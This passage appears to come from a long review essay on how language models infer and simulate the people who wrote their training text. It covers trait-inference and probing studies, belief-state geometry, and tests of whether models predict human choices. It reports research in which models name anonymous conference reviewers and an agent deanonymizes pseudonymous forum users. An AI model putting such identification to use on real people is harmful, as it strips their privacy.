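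Zhang and colleagues prove that without a low temperature, a model that exactly matches the average of the players can't beat the best of them, if each player is equally likely to have made any given move. The vote also works only if the players make different mistakes. If all three players in the example had preferred the same bad move, that move would have won the vote 60 to 40. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't exceed that rating, which the researchers link to less variety in its data.

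So a low temperature removes mistakes that differ from person to person but keeps those that most people share, such as falling for common traps. The resulting player doesn't resemble any particular human. The experiment measured only how well the networks played, so it provides little evidence about whether they chose moves as people do.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways a model can surpass the people in its data. It can take a vote among them, pick the right expert for each question, or combine what different experts know to answer a question none of them could. They studied all three with simulated experts who each knew part of a network of facts, and found that several kinds of variety in the data helped. A model that combines a nurse's knowledge with a plumber's could write text that no one person would have written, even if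 it predicted each of them separately in a perfectly human way.

### A model trained on Klingon

In early 2026, two commenters on Marks and colleagues' essay argued about what a language model would be like if it had learned from the writing of another species. They imagined two models of the same design, one trained on English and the other on the writing of the Klingons, the warrior species in *Star Trek*.

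The first commenter thought the models would differ in important ways. The same network design can learn useful categories from correctly labelled pictures or memorise random labels, so what it learns depends on the data. The simplest program that predicts English web text, by a network's standard of simplicity, must be able to predict human moral judgements. A model trained on Klingon text would learn nothing about humans, so it couldn't predict those judgements.

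The second commenter thought most of what the models learned would be the same. Vinegar and baking soda react the same way on every planet, and mathematics and logic are the same everywhere too. The two models would also share traits that no human has. Either could write an entire file of code token by token without getting tired or bored, and would begin its next session with no memory of the last. The commenter added that any two species that evolved over billions of years would probably have more in common with each other than with networks trained on their writing.

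The first commenter replied that a model learns about chemistry only through what people write about it. Models answer better when they write out their reasoning, which suggests that some of the reasoning happens in human language. Developers have also successfully trained assistants by having one language model judge another's answers against written principles. That would be hard to explain if the judging model had not learned what people mean by those principles.

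Both commenters accepted that the models would know the same chemistry but differ in what they knew about people. Much of their disagreement was about which kind of knowledge matters more. Knowledge of people seems more important for predicting what an assistant will do when someone asks it to lie.

But the argument about the simplest program doesn't show that the English model would work like a human, since both templates in the bit-count predict human moral judgements. The first commenter also pointed out that the English model could predict Romulans, another *Star Trek* species, because people have written so much fiction about them. Since no Romulan has ever written anything, the model could learn about them only from what others have written.

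### Who writes, and who is only written about

Some real people are in nearly the same position as the Romulans. Shepherds who have never posted anything online may appear in training text only in novels, news reports and tourist brochures. A model can learn from these how other people think shepherds talk, and more text of the same kind would make it better at predicting what novelists write.

People who write a lot aren't typical. One essayist complained that the internet over-represents loudmouths, know-alls and attention-seekers, and that writing leaves out most of what people know through their bodies, such as how to catch a ball. A commenter replied that the proportions may not matter much. Most chess players are far worse than Magnus Carlsen, but a strong enough model can still learn to predict him. Rare kinds of people also share most of their traits with common kinds, so a model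 can learn those traits from anybody.

The reply is right about a shared template, but less convincing about traits peculiar to a small group. Suppose a group wrote a million tokens out of ten trillion, and knowing its traits would save a hundredth of a bit on each of its tokens, or 10,000 bits in total. If describing those traits takes 50,000 bits, the shortest overall description leaves them out and treats the group as a slight variation on some larger one. A group that wrote ten times as much would save 100,000 bits and be worth describing. Carlsen is one person, but his games are famous and many sites reprint them.

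A model may also reduce people to stereotypes when it doesn't use all it has learned about them. The online essay *alignment fine tuning is character writing* reports that a base model given only a vague description of a character falls back on crude stereotypes. Given a story about a character instead, the model could answer as she would, even on subjects far from the story. This is one person's experience, not a controlled study, but it fits the idea that a model's prediction is a sum over possible writers. "A retired fisherman" could describe thousands of different men, and many sentences that begin that way were written by people who have never fished.

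A low temperature makes this worse. If 70% of the fishermen in the text complain about quotas, a model that always picks the most likely answer will make every fisherman complain about them. The same vote that removed the chess players' blunders would remove the 30% who don't complain. Giving the model more detail about one fisherman could correct this, but only if the model had learned how fishermen differ from one another.

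Some text has no single writer. Two firms may negotiate a contract clause by clause, and hundreds of people may edit an encyclopedia article. Programs write server logs and weather reports. A model has to predict all of these, so a template of one person can't be enough. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual markers of a conversation, it continued the text as if the request were a field in a programmer's notebook file. A network that already needs general machinery for such documents might use some of it for people too. An inhuman template would then add less complexity than it would if the network only had to predict people.

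Language models now write part of the text that later models learn from. Marks and colleagues think that writing about earlier chatbots already influences how newer assistants behave, and that each generation may add to a shared idea of what an AI assistant is like. This would be a character that developers and users made up within a few years, without basing it on any human's life.

Machine-written text can also reduce variety. Zenil and colleagues cite research in which models lost rare events when earlier models' output replaced the original training data. Adding that output to the original data could have very different effects. If replacement affects rare writers in the same way, the shepherd's few lines would be among the first to disappear.

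## Tests of what a model infers about a writer, from 2023

Andreas trained a small network on an invented encyclopedia with only three kinds of author. Starting in 2023, researchers gave large language models text by real people and asked the models who had written it. Others looked for the answer in the models' activations.

### Traits of strangers

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, from forums where people were likely to give away personal details. They spent about 112 hours reading every profile and recording whichever of eight traits they could work out, including age, sex, income and place of birth. They then gave the comments to nine language models and asked for the same traits. GPT-4's first answer matched 85.5% of the 1,066 labels that the researchers were fairly sure of, and one of its top three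 answers matched 95.2%. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%).

Some clues were slight. In one example, someone complains about always getting stuck at a junction "waiting for a hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns. The researchers also used a commercial tool to remove the places, names, dates and numbers it could find. Accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. On the labels that people had found easiest, accuracy fell from 85% to 44%, but on the few hardest it fell only from 69% to 62%. The tool evidently left in dialect and context that revealed a good deal.

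These scores measure agreement with human readers and exclude any trait the readers couldn't infer. *Language Models Model Us*, an online report on GPT-3.5, avoided both problems by using dating profiles from 2012, whose writers had stated their own traits. The model received about 300 words from each profile, and the sample was usually 300 people.

| Trait | Accuracy when ignoring the essay | GPT-3.5's accuracy |
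|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% |
| College education | 55.6% | 79% |
| Age (over 30 or not) | 53.2% | 66% |
| Sexuality | 93% | 67% |

Labeling every writer straight would have been correct about 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 did much worse because it gave too much weight to clues in the essays. A predictor that sums over possible writers has to weigh each clue against how common each kind of writer is.

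GPT-3.5's answers about age were also too confident. The researchers scored probabilities by adding up the squared errors, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. Always answering 50–50 scores 0.50. Giving 95% to one answer each time and being right 66% of the time scores about 0.62, because squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. GPT-3.5 scored 0.53 on age, slightly worse than a baseline that ignores the essays. When the researchers rescaled its probabilities to match how often it was right, it beat that baseline on both age and sexuality, so its answers contained information about both.

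A model might do well on old web pages because it has memorised them. Staab and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation and found only a few common links and quotations. *Language Models Model Us* repeated its gender test on student essays too recent for GPT-3.5's training data, and accuracy fell from 90% to 80%. The essays were on set topics, which may explain the whole drop, since people reveal less about themselves in a school essay than in a dating profile.

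### When the inference is a stereotype

A newer model did worse on some groups of people in a harder test. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B people's conversations with chatbots, after removing everything they had said outright about themselves. The model recognised 89% of the men but 50% of the women. It treated questions about Linux, software engineering or finance as signs of a man, and misread 165 of 360 women as men. It tended to place skilled Nigerian and Pakistani technology workers in the United States or Britain. It did not correctly identify the age group of any user over 45, and it put older people who discussed 3D modelling software into younger age groups.

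*DAIQ* (2025) sets a stricter standard. It asks models to guess the traits of someone whose question contains no demographic clue, and counts any guess as a mistake. That rule is sensible for an assistant, which is talking to one particular person, but a model in pretraining has a different task. If 80% of the people who ask a certain question about Linux are men, the model minimizes its log loss by giving "man" a probability of 0.8. If it had to answer in one word, it would say "man" every time and be wrong about every woman, even though its probabilities were exactly right.

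One-word answers therefore can't distinguish a well-calibrated predictor from one that has barely learned that some Linux users are women. Still, a good author model should improve on the stereotype as it reads more, and Llama was given long histories. It failed with everyone over 45, which suggests that it modeled older people crudely, at least when they wrote about technology.

### From a trait to a name

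janus tested whether a model could go further and name the writer. The text was a comment by Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes a great deal about AI, on the forum LessWrong. janus gave it to the GPT-4 base model, followed by a dash and the words "comment by", and looked at the probabilities for the next token. The name begins with the token "gw" in lower case or "G" in upper case, and janus found that the model nearly always completed both as Gwern's name. The model reported natural logarithms, −0.167 for "gw" and −2.597 for "G", so the total is

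e^(−0.167) + e^(−2.597) ≈ 0.846 + 0.074 = 0.92

The same test on a comment by the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes gave "Beth" a probability of about 6%, behind three other names. After Gwern's comment, the probability of "Beth" was about 0.005%, so her own comment made her name about 1,100 times as likely, which is about 10 bits of evidence. A weaker base model, davinci-002, gave "gw" 1.3% after Gwern's comment. The prompt did not mention LessWrong, but janus noted that the content revealed the forum, and that few people write in such detail about language models. Two comments are also a very small sample.

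Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested whether models could name the writers of 15,136 anonymous reviews, which 3,342 researchers had written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, so no model could have memorised who wrote them. Each model received one review, with no web access and no list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of the reviews. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, did so for 49%, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%. On texts from public sources, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it gave its answer a confidence of 25% or more.

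What the model memorised about particular authors can explain this result, though memorised texts can't. The researchers separately gave Fable 5.2 each reviewer's name and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. It identified the writer of 76% of reviews by people it rated 3, and of none by people it rated 0. On Reddit, it identified the writer of 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts in a forum over the previous year, and of 2% by users with none. One would expect these results if a network uses its capacity to describe individuals who wrote a lot, and represents everyone else as a variation on a type.

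Models identify writers partly from information about who works on which topics. Opus 5.5 could name an author for 12% of 34 new papers when given five keywords about each paper's topic, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text. Reviewers who cite their own work are also easier to identify. Fable 5.2 named 80% of the public reviewers who did this and 17% of those who didn't, though about half of all the public reviews appeared to be machine-written, and models could hardly ever name the people behind those. Wording also helps models identify reviewers. When Google's Gemini 4 Argon paraphrased a set of private reviews while keeping their content, the share that Argon and Opus 5.5 could each attribute fell from about 41% to about 15%.

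Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum, and had it write two comments in that person's style. They then asked Opus 5.5 who had written each one. It named the intended person at least once for 74 of the 166 users whom it had rated as familiar and identified from their real comments. It never did so for any of 149 users whom it had neither rated as familiar nor identified. This suggests that the model uses the same knowledge of a person to imitate their writing and to recognise it. It doesn't show that the imitations would fool a friend of the user, since the same model wrote and judged them.

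Models can also recognise text written by language models. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. When the model that wrote the text was recent, they could rarely name it and usually named an older one from the same company.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent with full internet access matched pseudonymous users of the forum Hacker News to real people with high precision. Such an agent may need very little stored knowledge of the person it identifies, because it can search for clues and compare candidates.

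### Reading traits from the activations

All these tests ask the model a question, and a model might work out a writer's age only when someone asks. A probe can show whether the information is already there. The researcher collects texts whose writers' ages are known, runs each through the model and records the activations at one point in the network as a list of numbers, h. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

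P(over 65 | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Training finds the weights w and the constant b that best fit the known ages, without changing the language model. The researcher then tests the probe on texts that weren't used in training. As one control, the researcher can scramble the ages before training, because a probe that still does well must be using something other than age.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to read a user's age, gender, level of education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. The training data were conversations in which GPT-3.5 or Llama played a user with a given trait. One set of probes read the activations after an added prompt asking the model about the user, and was 94% to 98% accurate on new conversations. Another set read them at the end of the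 user's message, without the added prompt, and was 91% to 96% accurate. The researchers then showed the readings to 19 people as they chatted. Average accuracy across the traits rose from about 55% early in the conversations to about 80% later, though seeing the readings may have changed how people wrote.

The dashboard also let users change the model's representation of them. In a follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how a user's traits changed the internal representation and tested whether that representation affected what the model did. They report that it did in every model they tested. Like Andreas's intervention on his small network, this result suggests that the models use the information rather than merely store it.

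*How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a paper on how to interpret probes' scores, found a different problem with the original accuracies. It trained a simple classifier on the same artificial conversations, using only short strings of words and letters and no language model. The classifier predicted every trait almost as well as the probes did. The probes that followed a question about the user were slightly better than the classifier on age, gender and status, and worse on education. The probes that read only the user's message were worse on all four.

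A language model playing a child may mention homework in almost every conversation. A probe that detected "homework" in the activations would seem to detect age. The paper concludes that the probes' accuracies don't establish that the language model has a model of the user, but don't rule one out. The interventions are better evidence, though changing a direction that represents "homework" rather than age might also make an assistant answer more simply. A convincing test would need users whose words don't reveal the trait so easily.

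Real conversations come closer to that, and probes do less well on them. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained probes on Gemma and Llama models, using two collections of people's conversations with chatbots. The probes beat both random guessing and always choosing the most common group, but only in some of the later layers. This fits the modest initial results of Chen and colleagues' probes with their 19 volunteers.

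Other recent replications also used artificial writers. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) studied a Qwen model that keeps a running summary of the text. A probe using less than 0.2% of the numbers in that summary estimated the ages of 300 invented authors with an average error of 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 for always guessing the middle age. The probe was closer than that guess for 216 of the 300. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* found that probes could accurately tell children, adolescents, adults and older adults apart in the small model Llama-3.2 3B. When one user replaced another in mid-conversation, the probes' estimate usually changed within about one turn, or immediately if the text announced the switch. An author model has to update this quickly to be useful in a forum thread, where the writer changes every few lines.

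### A belief as a point in a triangle

None of these experiments compares the network's internal state with the right answer at every token, because nobody knows exactly how much a sentence should reveal about its writer. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison possible by using text from tiny artificial processes. A transformer is the network design behind most current language models, and its residual stream is the list of activations that each layer reads and adds to.

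One of their processes is a machine that prints 0, then 1, then the result of a fair coin toss (0 or 1), and repeats. It has three hidden states, according to what it will do next. An observer who starts in the middle doesn't know the state, but can assign each one a probability, b. After the machine prints x, the new probability of state j is

b′(j) ∝ Σᵢ b(i) × P(print x and move to j | i)

This is Bayes' rule with an extra step, because the hidden state changes as the machine prints. Suppose the observer sees a 1. Either the machine was due to print 1, with weight 1/3, or it tossed the coin and got 1, with weight 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. In the first case it will toss the coin next, and in the second it will print 0. Rescaled to add up to 1, the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. The same calculation gives the other rows:

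| Seen so far | Will print 0 | Will print 1 | Will toss the coin | Probability that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

After both "1, 0" and "0, 1", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the odds for the digit after it differ. After "0, 1", the machine will toss the coin and then print 0. After "1, 0", the digit after next is 1 with a probability of 3/4. A network that kept only its prediction for the next digit would lose this distinction and predict the following digit less accurately. Writers pose the same problem, since a tenant about to threaten the agent and one about to give up may well choose the same next word.

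Since the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief is a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre stands for complete ignorance. For a more complicated three-state process, the possible beliefs form an intricate pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on that process's output, without showing it the states. They then searched its 64-dimensional activations for a plane on which each activation would land at the point for the correct belief, and found one that closely reproduced the pattern. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also held when they fitted the plane to 20% of the data and checked it on the rest, but collapsed to the centre when they shuffled the beliefs.

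Another process allows 36 distinct beliefs, many of which imply the same next token. Distances between the network's internal states matched distances between these beliefs very well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched differences in the next-token predictions much less well (0.31). So training on the next token alone had produced a record of information that mattered for predicting later tokens. This record was spread over several layers, none of which held all of it.

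Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network used these beliefs. They also mention a transformer that someone had built by hand, which predicts the second process perfectly without arranging its beliefs in this way. Training produced this arrangement in the networks, but good prediction doesn't require it.

### From three states to a person

Two later studies moved closer to ordinary language models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six existing models long strings of the letters F, Q and V from 40 hidden processes, chosen because the models could learn to predict them well. The models needed 5,000 to 10,000 letters to stabilize, after which probes could read the correct beliefs from their activations. The best R² for each model and process was between 0.83 and 0.99. Predictions stayed about as good when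 the researchers set the belief in the activations to the correct value, but became much worse when they set it to an unrelated value. This is evidence, which Shai and colleagues lacked, that the models use these beliefs to make predictions.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, hid a variable in readable English by pushing a model's activations in one of eight directions as it wrote, staying with each direction for about 20 tokens on average. A small transformer trained on the text learned to track which direction was active. A probe on the transformer picked the right direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text had been made and about 12% for guessing. The match with the ideal observer's probabilities (R² of 0.49) was much looser than in the purely artificial experiments.

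Variables are harder to find in ordinary text, where nobody planted them. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features arranged like the corners of a triangle or pyramid, and found 13 candidates. In five of them, the position inside the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Only one of these five also gave encouraging results when Levinson intervened on it, and it seemed to track whether a passage was in the first, second or third person. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. Most of the other candidates concerned grammar or style, and none concerned a trait such as the writer's age.

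Shai and colleagues suggest how their account might extend to people. A model would have to infer both which user is writing and what state that user is in, roughly as a reader might infer first that the writer is the tenant and then that she is losing patience. But a full belief about a person would be far too large to store as a point in such a shape. Twenty yes-or-no traits have about a million combinations, while one of the models that Balcells and colleagues tested has only 4,096 activations at each point in its residual stream. If the traits were independent, 20 numbers would be enough, and Jerpelea describes later work by Shai and colleagues in which networks kept separate beliefs about separate hidden variables. Real traits depend on one another, as education does on age, so a network has to keep some of those links and drop others. No experiment has yet shown which links networks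 keep for writers.

Even with these gaps, the evidence that language models hold detailed author models is strong. A model that can name an anonymous reviewer from one review must have stored a good deal about how that person writes and what they work on. But people also infer traits like these without imagining the writer's experience. Staab and colleagues found some of their answers with a search engine, and a person can know that drivers make hook turns in Melbourne without imagining driving there.

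A probe that correctly classifies the writer of a letter about a hospital appointment as over 65 shows that the network separates older writers from younger ones, and perhaps that it predicts different topics for them. Age also affects older people in ways they don't put down to age, such as through a slower memory or a friend's funeral, and the network could get the label right without containing anything that works like that. Predicting what the writer will decide about an operation would be a harder test, because knowing their age group would not be enough.

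## Tests of whether models predict people as they are, from 2024

Psychologists have large records of what people chose in experiments, including many choices that are hard to justify. Researchers can use these records to test whether a model predicts what people do, which is harder than guessing their age.

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) used choices between gambles. Suppose someone can have 3 points for certain, or an 80% chance of 4 points and otherwise nothing. The gamble's expected value, its average payout over many tries, is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points, so a person who always maximises expected value takes the gamble. But if someone values points at their square root, the gamble is worth 0.8 × √4 = 1.6 to them and the certain 3 points are worth √3 ≈ 1.73, so they take the 3 points.

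Suppose 70% of people turn down a gamble that a rational person would take. A predictor that gives the gamble a probability of 95% has an average log loss of 3.05 bits on their choices. The loss is 0.88 bits with the correct probability of 30%, and 1 bit with a probability of 50%. So predicting that everyone will choose rationally can lead to a much higher loss than giving both options equal odds.

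Liu and colleagues took 9,831 problems of this kind from choices13k, a collection in which at least 15 people had answered each problem. They asked five models which option a person would choose. The table shows how closely the models' predictions, made after step-by-step reasoning, correlated with people's real choices and with the option that had the higher expected value. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match.

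| Predictions by | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with higher expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |

People's actual choices correlated only 0.48 with expected value. All five models therefore overestimated how rational people are, and the two GPT-4 models did so most.

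GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with people's choices, whereas a predictor that followed expected value exactly would have reached 0.48. Where GPT-4o departed from expected value, it must often have departed in the same direction as people. When GPT-4 Turbo answered without step-by-step reasoning, its predictions matched people almost as well (0.60) but followed expected value much less (0.41).

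The wording of the prompt may explain part of the result. It stated that the person was choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which invites calculation. It also stated that people would receive 10% of their winnings as a bonus and nothing if they lost. The size of a loss therefore wouldn't matter to someone who wanted the largest bonus, so expected value isn't quite the rational standard for gambles with losses.

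Another variation suggests that GPT-4o could have predicted people's choices better. Giving the imagined gambler an age and a sex hardly changed its step-by-step predictions. When Liu and colleagues asked what a monkey would choose, the predictions followed expected value less closely and correlated more strongly with real people's choices (0.63, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 for the human profiles).

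### People overrate one another too

The gambles test whether a model's output is human-like. Liu and colleagues also tested whether models draw the same conclusions about other people as people do. For example, one person picks a bag holding a single black sweet over a bag holding four sweets of other colours. Another person takes a bag of four mixed sweets, one of them black, because it is the only bag available. The first choice is stronger evidence that the person likes black sweets.

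In a 2017 experiment, Alan Jern and colleagues asked people to rank 47 choices among sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular sweet. The rankings almost perfectly matched a theory in which the chooser is close to rational (a correlation of 0.98). When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. In a version with electric shocks instead of sweets, people followed the theory less closely, and GPT-4o's ranking correlated more strongly with people's (0.87) than with that of the best rational theory (0.74).

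So the models may have learned how people think about other people's choices, rather than how people choose. Training text would encourage this because someone who writes about a decision usually gives a reason for it, and because, as Liu and colleagues point out, editing removes mistakes from books and articles.

The researchers did not ask people to predict the gambles, so their results don't show whether people would make the same error to the same degree. An earlier experiment by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich suggests that people would at least err in the same direction. Its participants underestimated both how careful cautious people would be and how many risks risk-takers would take.

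If people predicted a gambler's choice by imagining making it themselves, they should be drawn to the certain 3 points and predict the choice correctly, as with the shoppers and the socks. The error is therefore some evidence that people use a theory for this task. It is weaker evidence about the models, because GPT-4o's answers also followed expected value closely (0.93) when Liu and colleagues asked it to make the choices itself. A model that predicted people from its own choices would make the same mistake as one with a bad theory of people.

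In the closest experiments on newer models, the models make their own choices instead of predicting people's, so the results don't show whether those models still overestimate how rational people are. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave variations on three pairs of gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The choices of the leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, closely followed expected value, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. The correlation for people was 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people's choices depart from expected value.

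Models without much training in reasoning were less rational, but their choices weren't very similar to people's either. No leading model's choices correlated with people's above 0.42. The order of the options and whether they were worded as gains or losses influenced these models more than they influenced people. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning accounted for most of the difference.

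*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) found that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini were both more cautious than people in lotteries, though o1-mini was closer to people than GPT-4o was. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that most models scored at least as well as people in a betting task, but followed more rigid strategies than people, who changed how much they risked as the odds changed.

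### Base models and assistants

Almost all these experiments used assistants. Developers reward assistants for correct answers, so an assistant might predict correct choices even if its base model had predicted the ones people actually make. Three papers from 2026 compare base models with assistants, and all three measure how human-like the models' output is.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests, in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with about 208,000 participants and 25.9 million responses. Each transcript contains the instructions and everything the participant saw and did. In one, a participant has to press E for real English words and R for invented ones, and presses R for "seaplane" by mistake. The researchers measured the probability that a model gave to each response,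 given the transcript so far. To do well, a model has to give some probability to wrong answers like this participant's.

Base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions in nearly every comparison. The effect size (the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the data) was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. By the usual rule of thumb even 0.2 is small, so post-training makes these predictions only slightly worse and doesn't wipe out what the base model learned.

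The gap is growing, however. Base models improved from one Qwen generation to the next, but the effect of instruction training rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. It was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's mental shortcuts and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. If so, some of the excess rationality in the gambling experiments came from post-training. Post-trained models also give more certain answers, which makes their predictions worse when people's answers vary. But their most likely answers were no more accurate than the base models', so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation.

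The researchers also gave the models details about each participant, including age, nationality, education and questionnaire results where available. This made almost no difference (effect sizes between −0.02 and 0.02), even in experiments on child development, where age matters a lot. That is surprising, given how much models can infer about a writer. A participant's earlier responses may already reveal most of what their age would. Or the models may have learned which traits go with which ways of writing but not how those traits affect performance on a memory test.

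In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-trained models on Reddit posts using perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the log loss in bits. Instruction-trained models typically had a perplexity 50% to 100% higher than their base models, or an extra 0.6 to 1 bit of loss per token, which is enormous by the standards of pretraining. Some of this gap may reflect a tendency to write like an assistant rather than lost knowledge of how Reddit users write.

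The same paper tried to reproduce experiments in which Americans share money with strangers. People give more to supporters of their own party, and real studies have measured this gap. The researchers had base models answer long interviews as invented people, then matched each life story to a real participant with similar traits, such as age, sex and politics. They also told the models what year it was.

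In one study, Democrats gave an average of 0.66 more to a fellow Democrat than to a Republican, and Republicans gave 0.65 more to a fellow Republican than to a Democrat. Given only a list of short answers about each person, Qwen-2.5 72B predicted gaps of 1.66 for Democrats and 0.26 for Republicans. Given life stories, it predicted 0.72 and 0.73. The life stories brought Qwen closer to the real figure in all eight comparisons across two games, but the improvement was less consistent in two other models.

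These games compared ways of describing a person, not base models with assistants. They also measured group averages, which may be why extra information helped here but not in the experiments of Binz and colleagues, who scored predictions of individuals. A model that had read a lot about political hostility in America could also produce the right gap from an outside theory of that hostility.

### Mixtures of people

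Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, explain the advantage of base models with Andreas's idea that a model represents the state of a speaker. They write the probability of a reply u in a conversation c as

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

where z stands for who is speaking and what they feel, believe and want. This is the sum over possible writers, with an integral because z can vary continuously. A base model can switch to whichever speaker fits the conversation. Post-training makes one speaker, the assistant, likely in every conversation, so the mixture narrows.

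Researchers tested seven base models and their post-trained versions on five collections of conversations. Each model wrote eight possible next turns for a human speaker. The researchers used a score called MAUVE to compare these turns with what people had written. The score is near 1 when two sets of texts cover the same range, and it falls if a model writes things people wouldn't or leaves out things they would. Base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on Reddit threads and on two collections of people's chats with AI. The post-trained models scored substantially lower, and the turns they wrote were much more like one another.

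In one travel-planning task, the speaker had a private list of wishes, including outdoor seating. The other person opened with "Hi, how are you doing today?" The real participant replied that they were fine and said thanks, and the base model's reply did the same. The post-trained model's reply was that it was good, followed immediately by a request for recommendations with outdoor seating. Post-trained models averaged 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per turn, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

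Part of this difference may come from the prompts. The base models continued the conversation, while the post-trained ones were told to play a user. But people who use assistants to simulate users normally prompt them that way.

Base models sometimes write turns that stray from the subject or from what the speaker wanted, so Kang and colleagues had a base model write several candidate turns and a post-trained model choose one without editing it. In another task, where customers book hotels and trains, they labelled each turn by its purpose, such as asking or informing, and compared three-turn sequences of these labels with those from real conversations. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the two models together scored 0.28, base models alone about 0.33, and post-trained models alone between 0.32 and 0.39.

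Some of the remaining faults seem to come from the limits of what text can teach. Kang and colleagues find it hard to make a model forget what a poorly educated person wouldn't know. Base models do make typical human mistakes, but less often than people do. Simulated people's personality traits also go together more regularly than real people's. This fits a network with a somewhat simplified theory of personality better than one containing something that works like a person.

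The paper also notes that text records what people say about their actions, which can differ from what they do. For example, someone who writes that they will start running on Monday may well not start. It recommends asking a simulated person what they have just done rather than what they will do, since people's reports of the past are more reliable than their plans.

Even the best of these scores measure only what the models write. Kang and colleagues argue that fooling a judge is a poor way to test that writing. In one version of the Turing test, where judges see a person and a program and say which is human, judges picked a GPT model as the human 70% of the time. The figure would have been 50% if the two had been indistinguishable, so the judges could evidently tell them apart but more often took the model for the human. This may be because the model always gave the sort of answer that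 seems most human, while real people give a wider variety of answers, including strange ones.

### Centaur

If post-training can make a model less human-like, different training might make it more so. Binz and many of the same colleagues had tried this in 2025 with a model called Centaur, described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They started from Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, containing about 10.7 million choices by 60,000 people. They left the original weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total. Only the participants' responses counted towards the loss, so they trained the model only to predict those choices.

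The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average loss on their choices was 0.44, in natural logarithms, which corresponds to giving the actual choice a probability of about 0.64 (e^(−0.44)). The loss was 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for the specialised models psychologists had built for particular experiments. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

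Centaur also predicted people better than plain Llama did in three experiments that were not in its training data. The first was a familiar task about spaceships and treasure, retold with magic carpets. The second had three slot machines, while the training data only had experiments with two or with more than three. The third used logic questions from a law school admission test, though the training data had no experiments on logical reasoning. In their later work, Binz and colleagues again found an improvement on new tasks, with an effect size of 0.28.

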